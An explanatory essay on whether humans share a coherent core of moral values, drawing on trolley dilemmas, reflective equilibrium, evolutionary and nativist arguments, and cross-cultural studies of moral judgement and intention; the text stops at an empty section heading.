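# Whether humans share a coherent core of values

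## What would it mean for humans to share a coherent core of values?

In moral psychology and ethics, the claim that humans share a coherent core of values means that nearly everyone has a set of values that fit together and explain much of what people say about particular cases. People who hold this view accept that moral disagreement is real and often bitter, but they think these shared values lie beneath it. Attitudes to homicide give the view some plausibility and also show what is hard about it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) note in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* that every culture prohibits killing in at least some form, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and about which offences deserve death. Observers can therefore disagree about whether cultures share a value with local exceptions or little more than a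 word.

A value is something, such as honesty or the relief of suffering, that a person treats as a reason for judging outcomes, acts or lives better or worse. A moral judgement is a verdict on a particular case, such as "it was wrong to lie to her", and an intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Researchers can record judgements but have to infer values from them, and much of the dispute is about whether that inference is sound.

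### Four claims in one

The thesis combines four claims. Values are *shared* if nearly all people hold them, whatever their society. They are *coherent* if a person can hold them all without contradiction, so that one ranking of options could produce all of that person's judgements. They are *stable* if they stay the same over time and despite morally irrelevant changes in how a case is presented. They form a *core* if they explain many of the person's other judgements and survive reflection.

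"Shared" values here are those that people actually hold in common. Isaiah Berlin used "universal values" in this descriptive sense, for values that a great many people in the vast majority of places do in fact hold. Amartya Sen instead uses the phrase for what all people have *reason* to value. On his reading, Gandhi did not mean that everybody already valued non-violence when he called it a universal value.

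None of the four claims implies the others. For example, two people may both care about honesty and kindness, but one always puts honesty first when they conflict, and the other always puts kindness first. Each is consistent, and they share the same list of values, but they will disagree whenever telling the truth would hurt someone because they rank those values differently.

Suppose everyone in a population approves of an operation when the doctor says that 90 of 100 patients survive it, but objects when the doctor says that 10 of 100 die. This is a framing effect, a change of judgement caused by wording or order while the facts stay the same. The members of this population agree completely, but their shared judgements are incoherent because no ranking can put the same operation both above and below doing nothing.

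Stability and coherence are also different properties. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives the same answers every year, has stable preferences, but they are incoherent because no ranking can fit all three. Someone else may hold a coherent set of values on Monday and a different one by Friday. A core, in turn, has to shape most of a person's other moral judgments. Nearly everyone may agree, consistently and for life, that torturing a child for fun is wrong, but that agreement settles almost nothing about taxation or euthanasia. A strict utilitarian does have a core, since most of her other judgments follow from concern for total welfare, but few people share it.

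Humanity's values as a whole could also be incoherent even if each person's values were coherent, unless people's rankings were fairly alike. Suppose three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person's ranking is coherent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

### Three trolley cases

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one or a few people would save more. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the best-known family of them, with a trolley driver who must choose between two tracks. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander and added variants. Awad and colleagues gave their participants these three:

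- **Switch.** A runaway boxcar is heading for five people. A man beside the tracks can flip a switch and divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Loop.** The side track curves back towards the five. If the man diverts the boxcar, it will hit one person on the side track, whose body will stop it before it comes round to the others.
- **Footbridge.** The man is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a large person. If he pushes that person off, the boxcar will kill the large person and slow down enough to spare the five. The man himself does not weigh enough to slow it.

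In every case, one person dies if the man acts and five die if he does not. The cases differ in whether the death is a means of saving the five or a side effect, and in whether the man must use personal force. Thomson's test for the first difference is whether he could still save the five if the one person vanished just beforehand. He could in Switch, but not in Loop or Footbridge, where he needs the person's body. Only Footbridge requires personal force. Loop therefore resembles Footbridge in the first respect and Switch in the second, and people tend to place it between them.

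Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley even in Loop, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference, though she granted that some people feel more discomfort about that case. She appealed to rights to explain why Footbridge is different. Toppling someone off a bridge, she argued, infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's right.

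### What a thought experiment is for

Cases like these are thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure: people imagine a situation, let it run or intervene in it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. In ethics, the result is normally a judgement, and the aim is often to separate two ideas that people had confused. The entry's example is another of Thomson's. Music lovers break into your home and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. He is innocent and has a right to life, yet you do not seem obliged to stay attached. If you are not, a right to life differs from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, and a fetus's right to life is not enough on its own to show that abortion is wrong. Opponents can dismiss the story as a useless fiction or tell a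 version of it that supports the opposite conclusion.

The method depends on stipulations, which are facts that the reader must assume. In Footbridge, the reader must assume that the large person's body will slow the boxcar. Stipulations are meant to hold everything fixed except one feature, so that a change in judgement must come from that feature. Thomson qualified her verdict on Switch with "other things being equal" and showed how they might easily not be: the five could be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who have tied the one to the side track. A reader who adds or removes a fact is judging a different case. This matters for refusals, where someone declines the option that a scenario offers or declines to judge the scenario on its own terms. A person who will not push may be expressing a value, or may doubt that a body can slow a boxcar.

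The question at the end of the story also matters. Thomson asked what is *permissible*. Everybody she consulted agreed Foot's driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought he must. Awad and colleagues asked "What should the man in blue do?", and a person who thinks turning is allowed but optional has no obvious answer.

### Four things people might have in common

Two people who agree about the trolley cases might give the same verdict on each case, rank the cases in the same order, give competing considerations the same weights, or hold views that would match after reflection. These levels of agreement are easy to confuse.

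Ann and Ben both find Switch the least objectionable of the three, Loop worse, and Footbridge worst. Suppose they each count 2 points against an act that uses the victim's body as a means and 3 points against one that requires a physical push. Switch then scores 0, Loop 2 and Footbridge 5. If Ann calls an act wrong when it scores above 4 and Ben when it scores above 1, only Ben will call Loop wrong. They disagree even though they share the same ranking and weights and neither has made a logical mistake. As Thomson remarks about a different case, judging which acts are worse than others does not by itself settle which are permissible.

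Carla has the same limit as Ann, 4, but reverses the weights, giving 3 points for using the body and 2 for the push. Nobody could tell her from Ann on the three standard cases, but a fourth, Shove Aside, shows the difference. The side track is empty, but the man can reach the switch in time only by pushing a bystander off a ledge to his death. The bystander's death does not help save the five.

| Case | Needs the body? | Needs a push? | Ann (limit 4) | Ben (limit 1) | Carla (limit 4) |
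|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | no | no | 0, permissible | 0, permissible | 0, permissible |
| Loop | yes | no | 2, permissible | 2, wrong | 3, permissible |
| Footbridge | yes | yes | 5, wrong | 5, wrong | 5, wrong |
| Shove Aside | no | yes | 3, permissible | 3, wrong | 2, permissible |

Ann thinks Shove Aside is worse than Loop, and Carla thinks the reverse, although they reach the same verdict on all four cases. The arithmetic is simplified (a push may well matter more when the body is also the means), but any positive weights on these two considerations produce the order Switch, Loop, Footbridge. Awad and colleagues find that order in the national averages of all 42 countries, alongside quite different rates of acceptance, so their finding barely constrains what the weights are.

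The weight people give a value can also be zero. Most people think an accidental wrong is less bad than an intentional one, but Awad and colleagues cite research in which the importance of this distinction varies across cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. Whether that counts as a shared value with variable weight or as a value that isn't shared depends on the level the speaker has in mind.

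### Reflective equilibrium

Whether people would agree after reflection depends on what reflection involves. The standard account comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains it in detail. A person starts from considered judgements, which she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they fit. In the narrow version, she only makes her initial opinions consistent. The wide version also has her consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, so her views may change greatly. Rawls called even firm convictions, such as the rejection of religious intolerance,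 "provisional fixed points".

Thomson's treatment of Loop is a small example. She considered the Kantian principle that one may not treat a person merely as a means, which seemed to explain why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to give organs to five others. But the principle would also rule out turning the trolley in Loop, which she judged permissible, so she gave up the principle as an explanation and kept her judgement. Someone more confident in the principle could have kept it and concluded that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong.

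Reflective equilibrium produces coherence, so reaching it doesn't show that a person's values were coherent to begin with. If Ann reaches equilibrium, her values *can* be made consistent, but how much she had to give up along the way is better evidence of how consistent they were before. Critics point out that two people may reach conflicting equilibria, that the same person may reach different ones at different times, and that someone who starts with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might end with a consistent set of values that includes it. Whether longer and better-informed reflection would bring people's values closer together is a separate and largely empirical question.

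### Why moral realism is a different question

Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. The thesis that humans share a core of values does not presuppose them either. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A shared core would not prove realism, since people might agree because of common ancestry or the common needs of group life, and they might all be wrong. Realism does not require a shared core either, since some people may fail to recognize moral facts.

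Philosophers have more often argued from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan describes a more careful thesis, that moral realism is false if some disagreements would persist among people who are rational, willing to adjust to new evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Even this thesis faces a difficulty. Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realists say there are objective moral truths, not that all moral truths are objective, so there could still be objective truths elsewhere even if one dispute is intractable.

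In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) reverses the usual argument from disagreement against moral realism. He argues that if moral facts were independent of minds, we should expect a great deal of moral disagreement, but we find little, so realism is false. Since agreement and disagreement can both serve as premises for the same conclusion, it is reasonable to suspect that neither supports it much, and Singh argues that neither is evidence against realism at all.

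### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that humans share values would be agreement between societies that have had little contact, on questions that mean the same thing in each language. Agreement among internet users in many countries is weaker evidence, because they also share schooling and media. Finding a society where most people give no weight at all to something that others value would count against the claim that values are shared. If they merely gave it less weight than others do, that would count only against the claim that humans weigh their values the same way.

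The best evidence for *coherence* would be a single ranking that reproduces a person's judgements, including ones the researcher did not use to construct it. Circular preferences count against coherence, as do contradictory verdicts that persist when the person sees them side by side. But it can be hard to decide whether two verdicts contradict each other. Someone who accepts Switch and rejects Loop is inconsistent if the only difference is some extra track, but not if using a body matters. A defender of coherence can always find some difference between two cases to reconcile the verdicts, so that difference should count only if the person would also accept it as a reason in other cases.

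Tests of *stability* have to follow individuals. If 70 per cent of a sample approve of an act in March and 70 per cent approve in June, many people may still have switched in each direction. Steady answers from the same people, across long gaps and altered wording, support the claim unless those people are just remembering what they said last time. Reversals that follow a change in wording or order count heavily against it. A reversal that follows a new argument is harder to interpret, since the person may have applied an old value to something she had not noticed before.

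A few values are good candidates for a person's *core* if they let a researcher predict her judgements in areas the researcher hasn't yet asked about, and if she keeps them under criticism and gives up other values to save them. The claim fails if her judgements about killing, fairness and loyalty have little to do with one another, or if the principles she calls fundamental are the first she drops in a hard case.

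## Why might all humans have the same basic moral psychology?

Genetics, a comparison with language, and the problems of living in groups each give a reason to expect a common moral psychology, even before asking people in different societies what they think. These reasons mostly concern the mental machinery that produces moral judgements, so showing that humans also share values takes a further step.

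### Why complex machinery should be universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, base their argument on how sexual reproduction mixes genes. An adaptation is a feature that evolved because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as the womb, has many parts that work only together, and building it may take hundreds or thousands of genes. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If the necessary genes varied from person to person, children would inherit some of the parts without the others.

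*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an online essay that restates the argument for general readers, gives a numerical example. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each with a frequency of ten per cent in the population. The chance of having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and a gene that is useful that rarely will hardly spread. Even if every gene had a frequency of 99 per cent, only about 37 per cent of people would have the full set for an adaptation that needed 100 of them. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve step by step. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone, and once nearly everyone carries it, a gene B that depends on A can spread as well. By the time an adaptation is complex, everyone has some version of it.

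Stomachs fit this pattern. They vary in size, shape and acidity, but practically everyone has one, and the basic design is the same. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind. If humans have a complex mechanism that regulates aggression, then everyone should have it, although some people may inherit a lower threshold for becoming aggressive. The two sexes are a limited exception, because men and women carry nearly all the same genes, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which of two designs develops.

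Applied to morality, the argument predicts that no population will lack a complex moral mechanism that other populations have, and that genetic differences between people will be differences of degree. It does not predict that moral traits will be highly heritable. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so the number of legs at birth, which is two for almost everyone, has a heritability of about zero.

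This argument applies only if humans have a complex adaptation for moral judgement. Morality might instead be like chess, which people play using general mental abilities. In that case the abilities would be universal, but the rules might not be. Yudkowsky also overstates the genetics slightly when he calls complex adaptations "necessarily universal". A commenter on his essay pointed out that a gene B that helps only alongside gene A can still spread when a fifth of the population carries A, as long as B does no harm without A, because selection for B is then five times weaker. This correction is fair for a pair of genes, but it makes little difference to an adaptation with hundreds of parts.

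### Distinctions that nobody taught

Proponents of moral grammar try to show that people have specialised moral machinery, using language as their model. English speakers accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" and reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Few can state the rule, nobody teaches it, and young children do not break it. The linguist Noam Chomsky inferred from such cases that children have innate principles that limit which grammars they consider. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) distinguishes operative knowledge, which guides what people do, from expressed knowledge, which they can put into words. A baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball has operative knowledge of its path, whether or not she knows the equation.

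Many moral judgements seem to work this way, since even adults sometimes cannot justify verdicts they feel sure of. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explains judgements about trolley cases with two rules that he thinks people know tacitly. One prohibits intentional battery, roughly harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. The other, the principle of double effect, says that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good enough end, even if it would be wrong as an end or a means. Together they forbid the push in Footbridge, because it uses battery as a means, but allow the man to flip the switch.

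Flipping the switch has both a good effect and a bad one, so to apply these rules, a person has to work out which the man intends. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) complain in *Presumed Innocent* that many theories of moral judgement ignore this problem or simply assume a solution.

Mikhail's main argument for innateness is that children are taught too little to learn such rules. When an adult tells a child "don't hit other children", the command fits rules against hitting, hurting, and hurting on purpose, among many others. Yet children come to make judgements that depend on much finer distinctions than any they have heard, so he argues that something in the child must already exclude most of the alternatives. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), Mikhail defends this argument against Chandra Sripada, who he thinks wrongly treats what children have to learn as a list of simple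 commands.

If Mikhail is right, people in every society should distinguish means from side effects, children should do so early and without lessons, and moral systems should vary only within limits. Hauser and colleagues describe those limits as principles that are the same everywhere, with parameters that experience sets to one of a few options. One parameter might determine whose death the ban on killing covers. The order that Awad and colleagues found in 42 countries fits the first prediction, but it would also fit any theory on which people everywhere learn the same distinction. Mikhail claimed only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

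### Learning the distinctions from examples

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that children have too little evidence. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) replies that a sensible learner can infer a subtle rule from very few examples. It uses the "size principle", which also helps explain how people learn words. If two hypotheses fit all the examples, the learner should prefer the one that covers fewer cases, and each new example should strengthen that preference.

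Suppose a nursery has a rule about toys on the stairs. The narrow version forbids putting toys there. The broad version also forbids leaving them there when someone else put them down. There are ten equally likely ways to break the narrow rule and twenty to break the broad one, ten of which are failures to pick something up. A child sees three others scolded, each for *putting* a toy on the stairs. Each scolding had a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 20 under the broad one, so the three together favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2). If she began with even odds, she should now be about 89 per cent confident that the rule covers only what people do and not what they allow, even though nobody has mentioned that distinction to her. May notes in a review of a later book by Nichols that a belief formed this way is learned unconsciously but is still rational.

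In practice people need even less evidence. Nichols and colleagues found that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. In the nursery, one example would give odds of only 2 to 1, so people must bring some prior expectation. That expectation could be innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest instead that people expect new rules to be about acts because most of the rules they already know are. They also found that training could shift the expectation, which is evidence against a fixed innate principle but not against an innate starting point that experience can override.

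The learning account also has gaps. A child cannot weigh hypotheses about intentions unless she can already think about intentions. And the difference between doing and allowing does not explain why people judge Switch and Loop differently, because the man acts in both. The size principle could explain this only if the wrongs children hear about are mostly harms that someone intended as an end or used as a means. Counting examples in what adults say to children would do more to settle this than further argument about what children could learn.

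The two accounts also make different predictions about children in a society where adults regularly blame people for accidents. These children should pay little attention to intention if they learn from examples, but should still find the distinction between accidental and intentional harm natural if it is innate. Awad and colleagues cite evidence from small-scale societies without this distinction, which fits the learning account better. The evidence is not decisive, since people may recognise an accident and still have reasons to demand compensation.

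Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence that moral judgement follows principles and parameters, but they think people learn some moral rules so easily that the brain must somehow be prepared for them. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence that morality is innate unpersuasive. Some preparation seems likely, given how much a learner must already understand about other minds, but a detailed innate code does not.

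If children learn their rules from examples, they will share values only as far as their examples are alike. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed violations of a new rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups, to 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. They argue that ordinary statistical inference can explain how people learn rules that apply only to certain groups, without assuming a deep-rooted tribal bias. The same child could therefore grow up believing "never steal" or "never steal from our own people", depending on the examples she saw.

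### The same problems everywhere

Societies could also arrive at similar values because they face similar problems. In his theory of "morality as cooperation", the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together. He uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to distinguish seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession.

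Returning favours shows how this works. If each favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver, two people who help each other both end up 2 ahead. Someone who accepts help and gives none ends up 3 ahead and leaves the other person 1 behind. Cheating gains more in a single exchange, but people who will meet again and can refuse to help cheats do better by reciprocating. Herders and bankers both face this problem, and both have a use for gratitude, trust and anger at people who don't return favours.

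Curry's theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good, which he and his colleagues tested on records from 60 societies. It also predicts that societies will rank the seven differently if their most pressing problems differ. For example, a people under constant attack might value bravery more than a people at peace would.

Humans could share all of this without having innate moral rules. Natural selection could have produced a tendency to return favours, but people could also learn by trial and error that returning favours pays off, or copy their more successful neighbours. Similarly, separate peoples have built boats with hulls, and we don't infer from this that there is a gene for building hulls. Tooby and Cosmides, however, think successful cooperation depends on a surprising number of specialised mental procedures. We could not settle this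 disagreement by finding that everyone approves of reciprocity.

A more serious difficulty is that one problem can have several stable solutions. Suppose two hunters have ten pieces of meat, and each names a share. If the shares add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they fight and the meat spoils. When both expect an even split, neither can gain by asking for a different share. The same is true if both expect the elder to take seven and the younger three. A society that divides equally and one that favours elders have both solved the same problem. Curry's theory explains why both have rules of division and resent people who break them, but it does not explain why anyone should prefer one rule to the other, or determine whether outsiders should get any meat.

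### The same machinery with different inputs

A commenter in a discussion of psychological unity on the website LessWrong imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object someone first hands it. Two identical machines, one given a paperclip and the other a pencil, would pursue different goals forever, and the difference would not come from a fault or a misunderstanding. If experience sets people's ultimate values in the same way, people with the same moral psychology could still disagree fundamentally.

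Tooby and Cosmides already accept much of this. They claim that *innate* psychology is universal, but they expect *manifest* psychology, the traits and behaviour that observers can see, to vary with circumstances. They also think that some early experiences may have permanent effects. They write that an infant in a Yanomamo village can expect a life of violent conflict, while one in a !Kung San band can expect relative peace. The same mechanism might respond to early signs of violence by preparing one child for aggression, and leave the other more peaceable. Yudkowsky, asked by a reader whether his principle also covered ideas, replied that it did not hold for human artifacts or for memes (ideas and practices that people pass on), because people can change many parts of a design at once. Moral codes consist largely of such ideas and practices, so the argument about genes gives no direct reason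 to expect them to agree.

Values that refer to oneself or one's own side pose a further problem. In the comments on Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), one reader described two warring nations that each regard the other as worthless, and counted this as evidence of psychological unity because both follow the same rule of "us versus them". The two nations do share a psychological mechanism, but "our side should win" means a different outcome for each, and the best outcome for one is the worst for the other.

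But humans are not something maximizers, because they don't adopt just any goal they are given. Tooby and Cosmides point out that people differ much more in their favourite hat colours and their beliefs about gods than in their desire to breathe or avoid pain. They expect the least variation in whatever mattered most to our ancestors' reproduction. Teaching children to seek pain for its own sake should be far harder than teaching them which gods to worship. Even the commenter who invented the machine thought that people generally have similar ultimate values but rank them differently, for example when choosing between dying with honour and living in disgrace. This weaker objection is compatible with a common list of values, but it gives us no reason to expect people to weigh those values the same way or agree about whose interests count.

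### Inherited differences and psychopathy

Genes can also change the settings of shared psychological mechanisms, and a biologically small change can be morally large. Ann and Ben disagreed about Loop only because their limits differed, and Tooby and Cosmides expect thresholds like these to vary between people.

Simple genetic changes can spread quickly. According to Sotala's summary of their book, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years, but stress how fast minor ones spread. Their best example is the ability to digest milk. It seems to have been absent from central and northern Europe 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent of people there now have it. The book's claims about the minds of particular populations are much more speculative and remain contested. The spread of a single-gene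 change in digestion does not show that concern for others has changed in the same way.

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, looks like a counterexample to the idea that everyone has the same moral machinery, because some people with it seem to have no moral concern. Mutations or injuries may have disabled mechanisms that nearly everyone else has, just as some people are blind even though humans share a visual system. Alternatively, people with psychopathy may have the usual mechanisms, which rarely operate because their thresholds are so high. Tooby and Cosmides warn that a difference of degree can be mistaken for the absence of a mechanism. If the second explanation is right, psychopathy would be the far end of a range that includes everyone, and milder deficits in moral concern would be fairly common.

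Psychopathy would be a bigger problem for the universal view if natural selection maintained it as an alternative strategy. Exploiters might do well while rare, because most people they meet are trusting, and badly once common. Tooby and Cosmides set a high standard for claims like this. The traits must form a coordinated pattern that makes adaptive sense, the strategy must become less successful as it spreads, and a realistic model of that decline must predict how many people actually follow it. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had met this standard.

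Psychopathy also gives reason to doubt that people's moral judgements reveal what they care about. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that offenders with psychopathy judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but do not care. James Blair had found in 1995 that such offenders failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions, so the evidence is mixed, and both samples were small. But if Cima and colleagues are right, two people can make the same moral judgements even though only one of them gives any weight to the suffering of others. Psychopathy is too rare to refute the claim that nearly all people share certain values, but it does mean that a universal grammar of moral *judgement*, if there is one, would not by itself show that moral concern is universal.

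### From machinery to values

The case for a shared basic moral psychology is fairly strong. Nearly all humans can probably read intentions, learn rules from a few examples and keep track of who cooperates, and they use these abilities on problems that arise in every society. A people who saw nothing good in helping kin or returning favours would be surprising. But the arguments don't establish how much weight people give to each value, whom they apply it to, or which of several workable rules they settle on.

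They also give little reason to expect coherence. Tooby and Cosmides themselves hold that natural selection tends to produce separate mechanisms for separate problems, such as a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. A mechanism for helping kin and one for dealing fairly with strangers may motivate an official whose brother has applied for a job to do opposite things. All humans could share this conflict, unless they also have a consistent way of trading off such motives, as Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues propose.

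## Do people in different societies make the same moral judgements?

When researchers ask people in many societies the same moral questions, how much agreement they find depends on what they count as agreement. People tend to agree about which of two acts is worse and which considerations are relevant to an issue. They agree much less about whether a particular act is permissible or how much a consideration such as intention should count.

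### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues studied sacrificial dilemmas on the Moral Machine, a popular website. Visitors saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and chose between two pictures, each showing an option open to the man and its outcome. The researchers analysed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries, in ten languages, who had judged all three cases. In every country, people chose to sacrifice the one person most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81, 72 and 51 per cent respectively.

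The verdicts varied much more. American participants were much more willing to sacrifice someone than Chinese or Japanese participants. That comparison exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the Western countries most accepting of such sacrifices, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Asian countries. How much worse participants found Footbridge than Loop also varied by country. The difference between Switch and Loop was small and about the same size in all the large samples.

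Percentages of yes-or-no answers can't separate people's weights from their limits, so they don't establish that cultures agree about using a person's body and disagree about pushing. On the weights that Ann and Ben shared, Loop scored 2 and Footbridge 5, so only people whose limit lies between those scores will accept Loop and reject Footbridge. A country with more of these people would have a larger gap between the two cases than a country with fewer, even if everyone in both countries used the same weights.

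Awad and colleagues think that part of the variation comes from relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with mobility data, higher mobility was associated with greater acceptance of sacrifice in Switch, Loop and Footbridge (correlations of 0.67, 0.56 and 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). The association remained after they controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They suggest that people who cannot easily replace their friends take care not to alienate them, and that endorsing sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy. If so, countries may differ partly in what people feel free to say, although the researchers add that social pressure could also make some opinions unthinkable.

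This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because a handful of Asian countries account for most of the correlation. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of farmers in Nicaragua, also seems to count against it. The paper describes small-scale societies in general as close-knit places where people spend their days among others they know well. The explanation might lead us to expect people there to be cautious about sacrifice, but the study reports high acceptance of it in trolley cases. A single population cannot overturn a pattern across 23 countries, but this result suggests that close ties alone don't make people reject sacrifice.

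The website's participants also selected themselves. Of the about 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. Young, educated people who enjoy online dilemmas may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots, which would inflate the agreement between countries. Better samples exist, but for fewer places. Awad and colleagues cite a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, who used random samples of 1,000 people and found that Americans, Russians and Chinese all accepted sacrifice more in Switch than in Loop. The verdicts still differed between countries. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) reports that 81 per cent of Americans, 63 per cent of Russians and 52 per cent of Chinese thought it permissible to kill one person to save five in the classic trolley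 case.

### Do individuals follow the national order?

The order of the national percentages doesn't show that each person ranks the cases in that order. The table describes two invented countries of 100 people each that would both report exactly 81, 72 and 51 per cent.

| Switch | Loop | Footbridge | People in Country A | People in Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 51 | 32 |
| yes | yes | no | 21 | 21 |
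| yes | no | no | 9 | 28 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 19 |
| no | no | no | 19 | 0 |

In Country A, everyone's answers are consistent with ranking the cases Switch, Loop, Footbridge, from most to least acceptable. In Country B, 19 people would push a man off a bridge but would not flip a switch, which reverses that order. Country A's answers are also weaker evidence for a universal ranking than they seem. Seventy people there give the same answer to all three cases, so their answers don't rank the cases, and the other 30 only sort them into two groups.

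A country like B would be surprising, but national percentages cannot rule it out. To do that, researchers need to look at each person's set of answers. Awad and colleagues collected these sets and made them public, but they support their universal order with percentages for each case.

Arutyunova and colleagues had 659 internet users, about half from Russia and half from the United States, Britain and Canada, each rate 30 dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". The dilemmas included 18 matched pairs, and since each participant rated both dilemmas in a pair, the researchers could compare the same person's answers. On average, both groups judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact more harshly than harm without it. This is better evidence of a shared order than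 a separate percentage for each dilemma would be, but a minority with strong views could still produce these averages.

Participants who were lenient about one dilemma tended to be lenient about the others, which we would expect if people often differ in their limits, as Ann and Ben do. Russians were less accepting of sacrifice overall, but the difference appeared only among men.

The moral distinction between harmful actions and omissions may not be universal. Arutyunova and colleagues cite research on a rural Mayan population who, like the Western participants, judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but regarded harmful actions and omissions as about equally bad.

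### How much intention matters

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) looked beyond internet users and interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The other two, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

The participants heard stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took somebody's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character did it deliberately or had a motive for doing it. In others he did it by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for his own, or had a good reason not to do it. The participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what other people would think of him.

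With all ten societies combined, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of receiving a judgement one step harsher on the five-point scale. The effect varied greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Societies differed most about theft and least about the food taboo, for which intention mattered little in every society. Even for the poisoned well, which participants thought the most harmful act, intention mattered a lot in the two Western societies and little or not at all in some of the others.

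Another set of stories gave a man various excuses for hitting someone. Almost everywhere, people were much more lenient if he was defending himself or had to reach a bucket to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also made large allowances for insanity and for honest mistakes, such as stepping in to stop a fight that was really a game, but people on Yasawa did not. No society was more lenient because the man sincerely thought hitting weak people was a good way to toughen them up.

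Barrett and colleagues therefore reject the idea that intention plays much the same role in moral judgement everywhere, but accept the weaker claim that people in every society take some reasons for acting into account. The societies differ in how much weight they give to intention, which many Western philosophers would put near the centre of morality. The figures for single societies are uncertain, however, because each had only about 32 participants, split between the deliberate and accidental versions of a story. The missing effect among the Himba therefore does not prove that they give intention no weight.

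People may also understand intention and still treat it as irrelevant. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes attitudes to incest in Madagascar. Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that the same people readily consider intention when they discuss other wrongs, and even for incest when the question is who deserves blame. They are also thinking about the more troubling question of what such unions would do to society.

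Westerners sometimes disregard intention too. Barrett and colleagues give the example of speeding, where a driver must pay the fine even if she didn't mean to break the limit. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* argues more generally that people everywhere judge by visible acts and outcomes alone in some contexts. Societies may differ mainly in how many contexts they treat this way. That would still be a real and important moral disagreement, because societies could differ over whether to blame someone who took the wrong bag by mistake.

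### Who did it, and to whom

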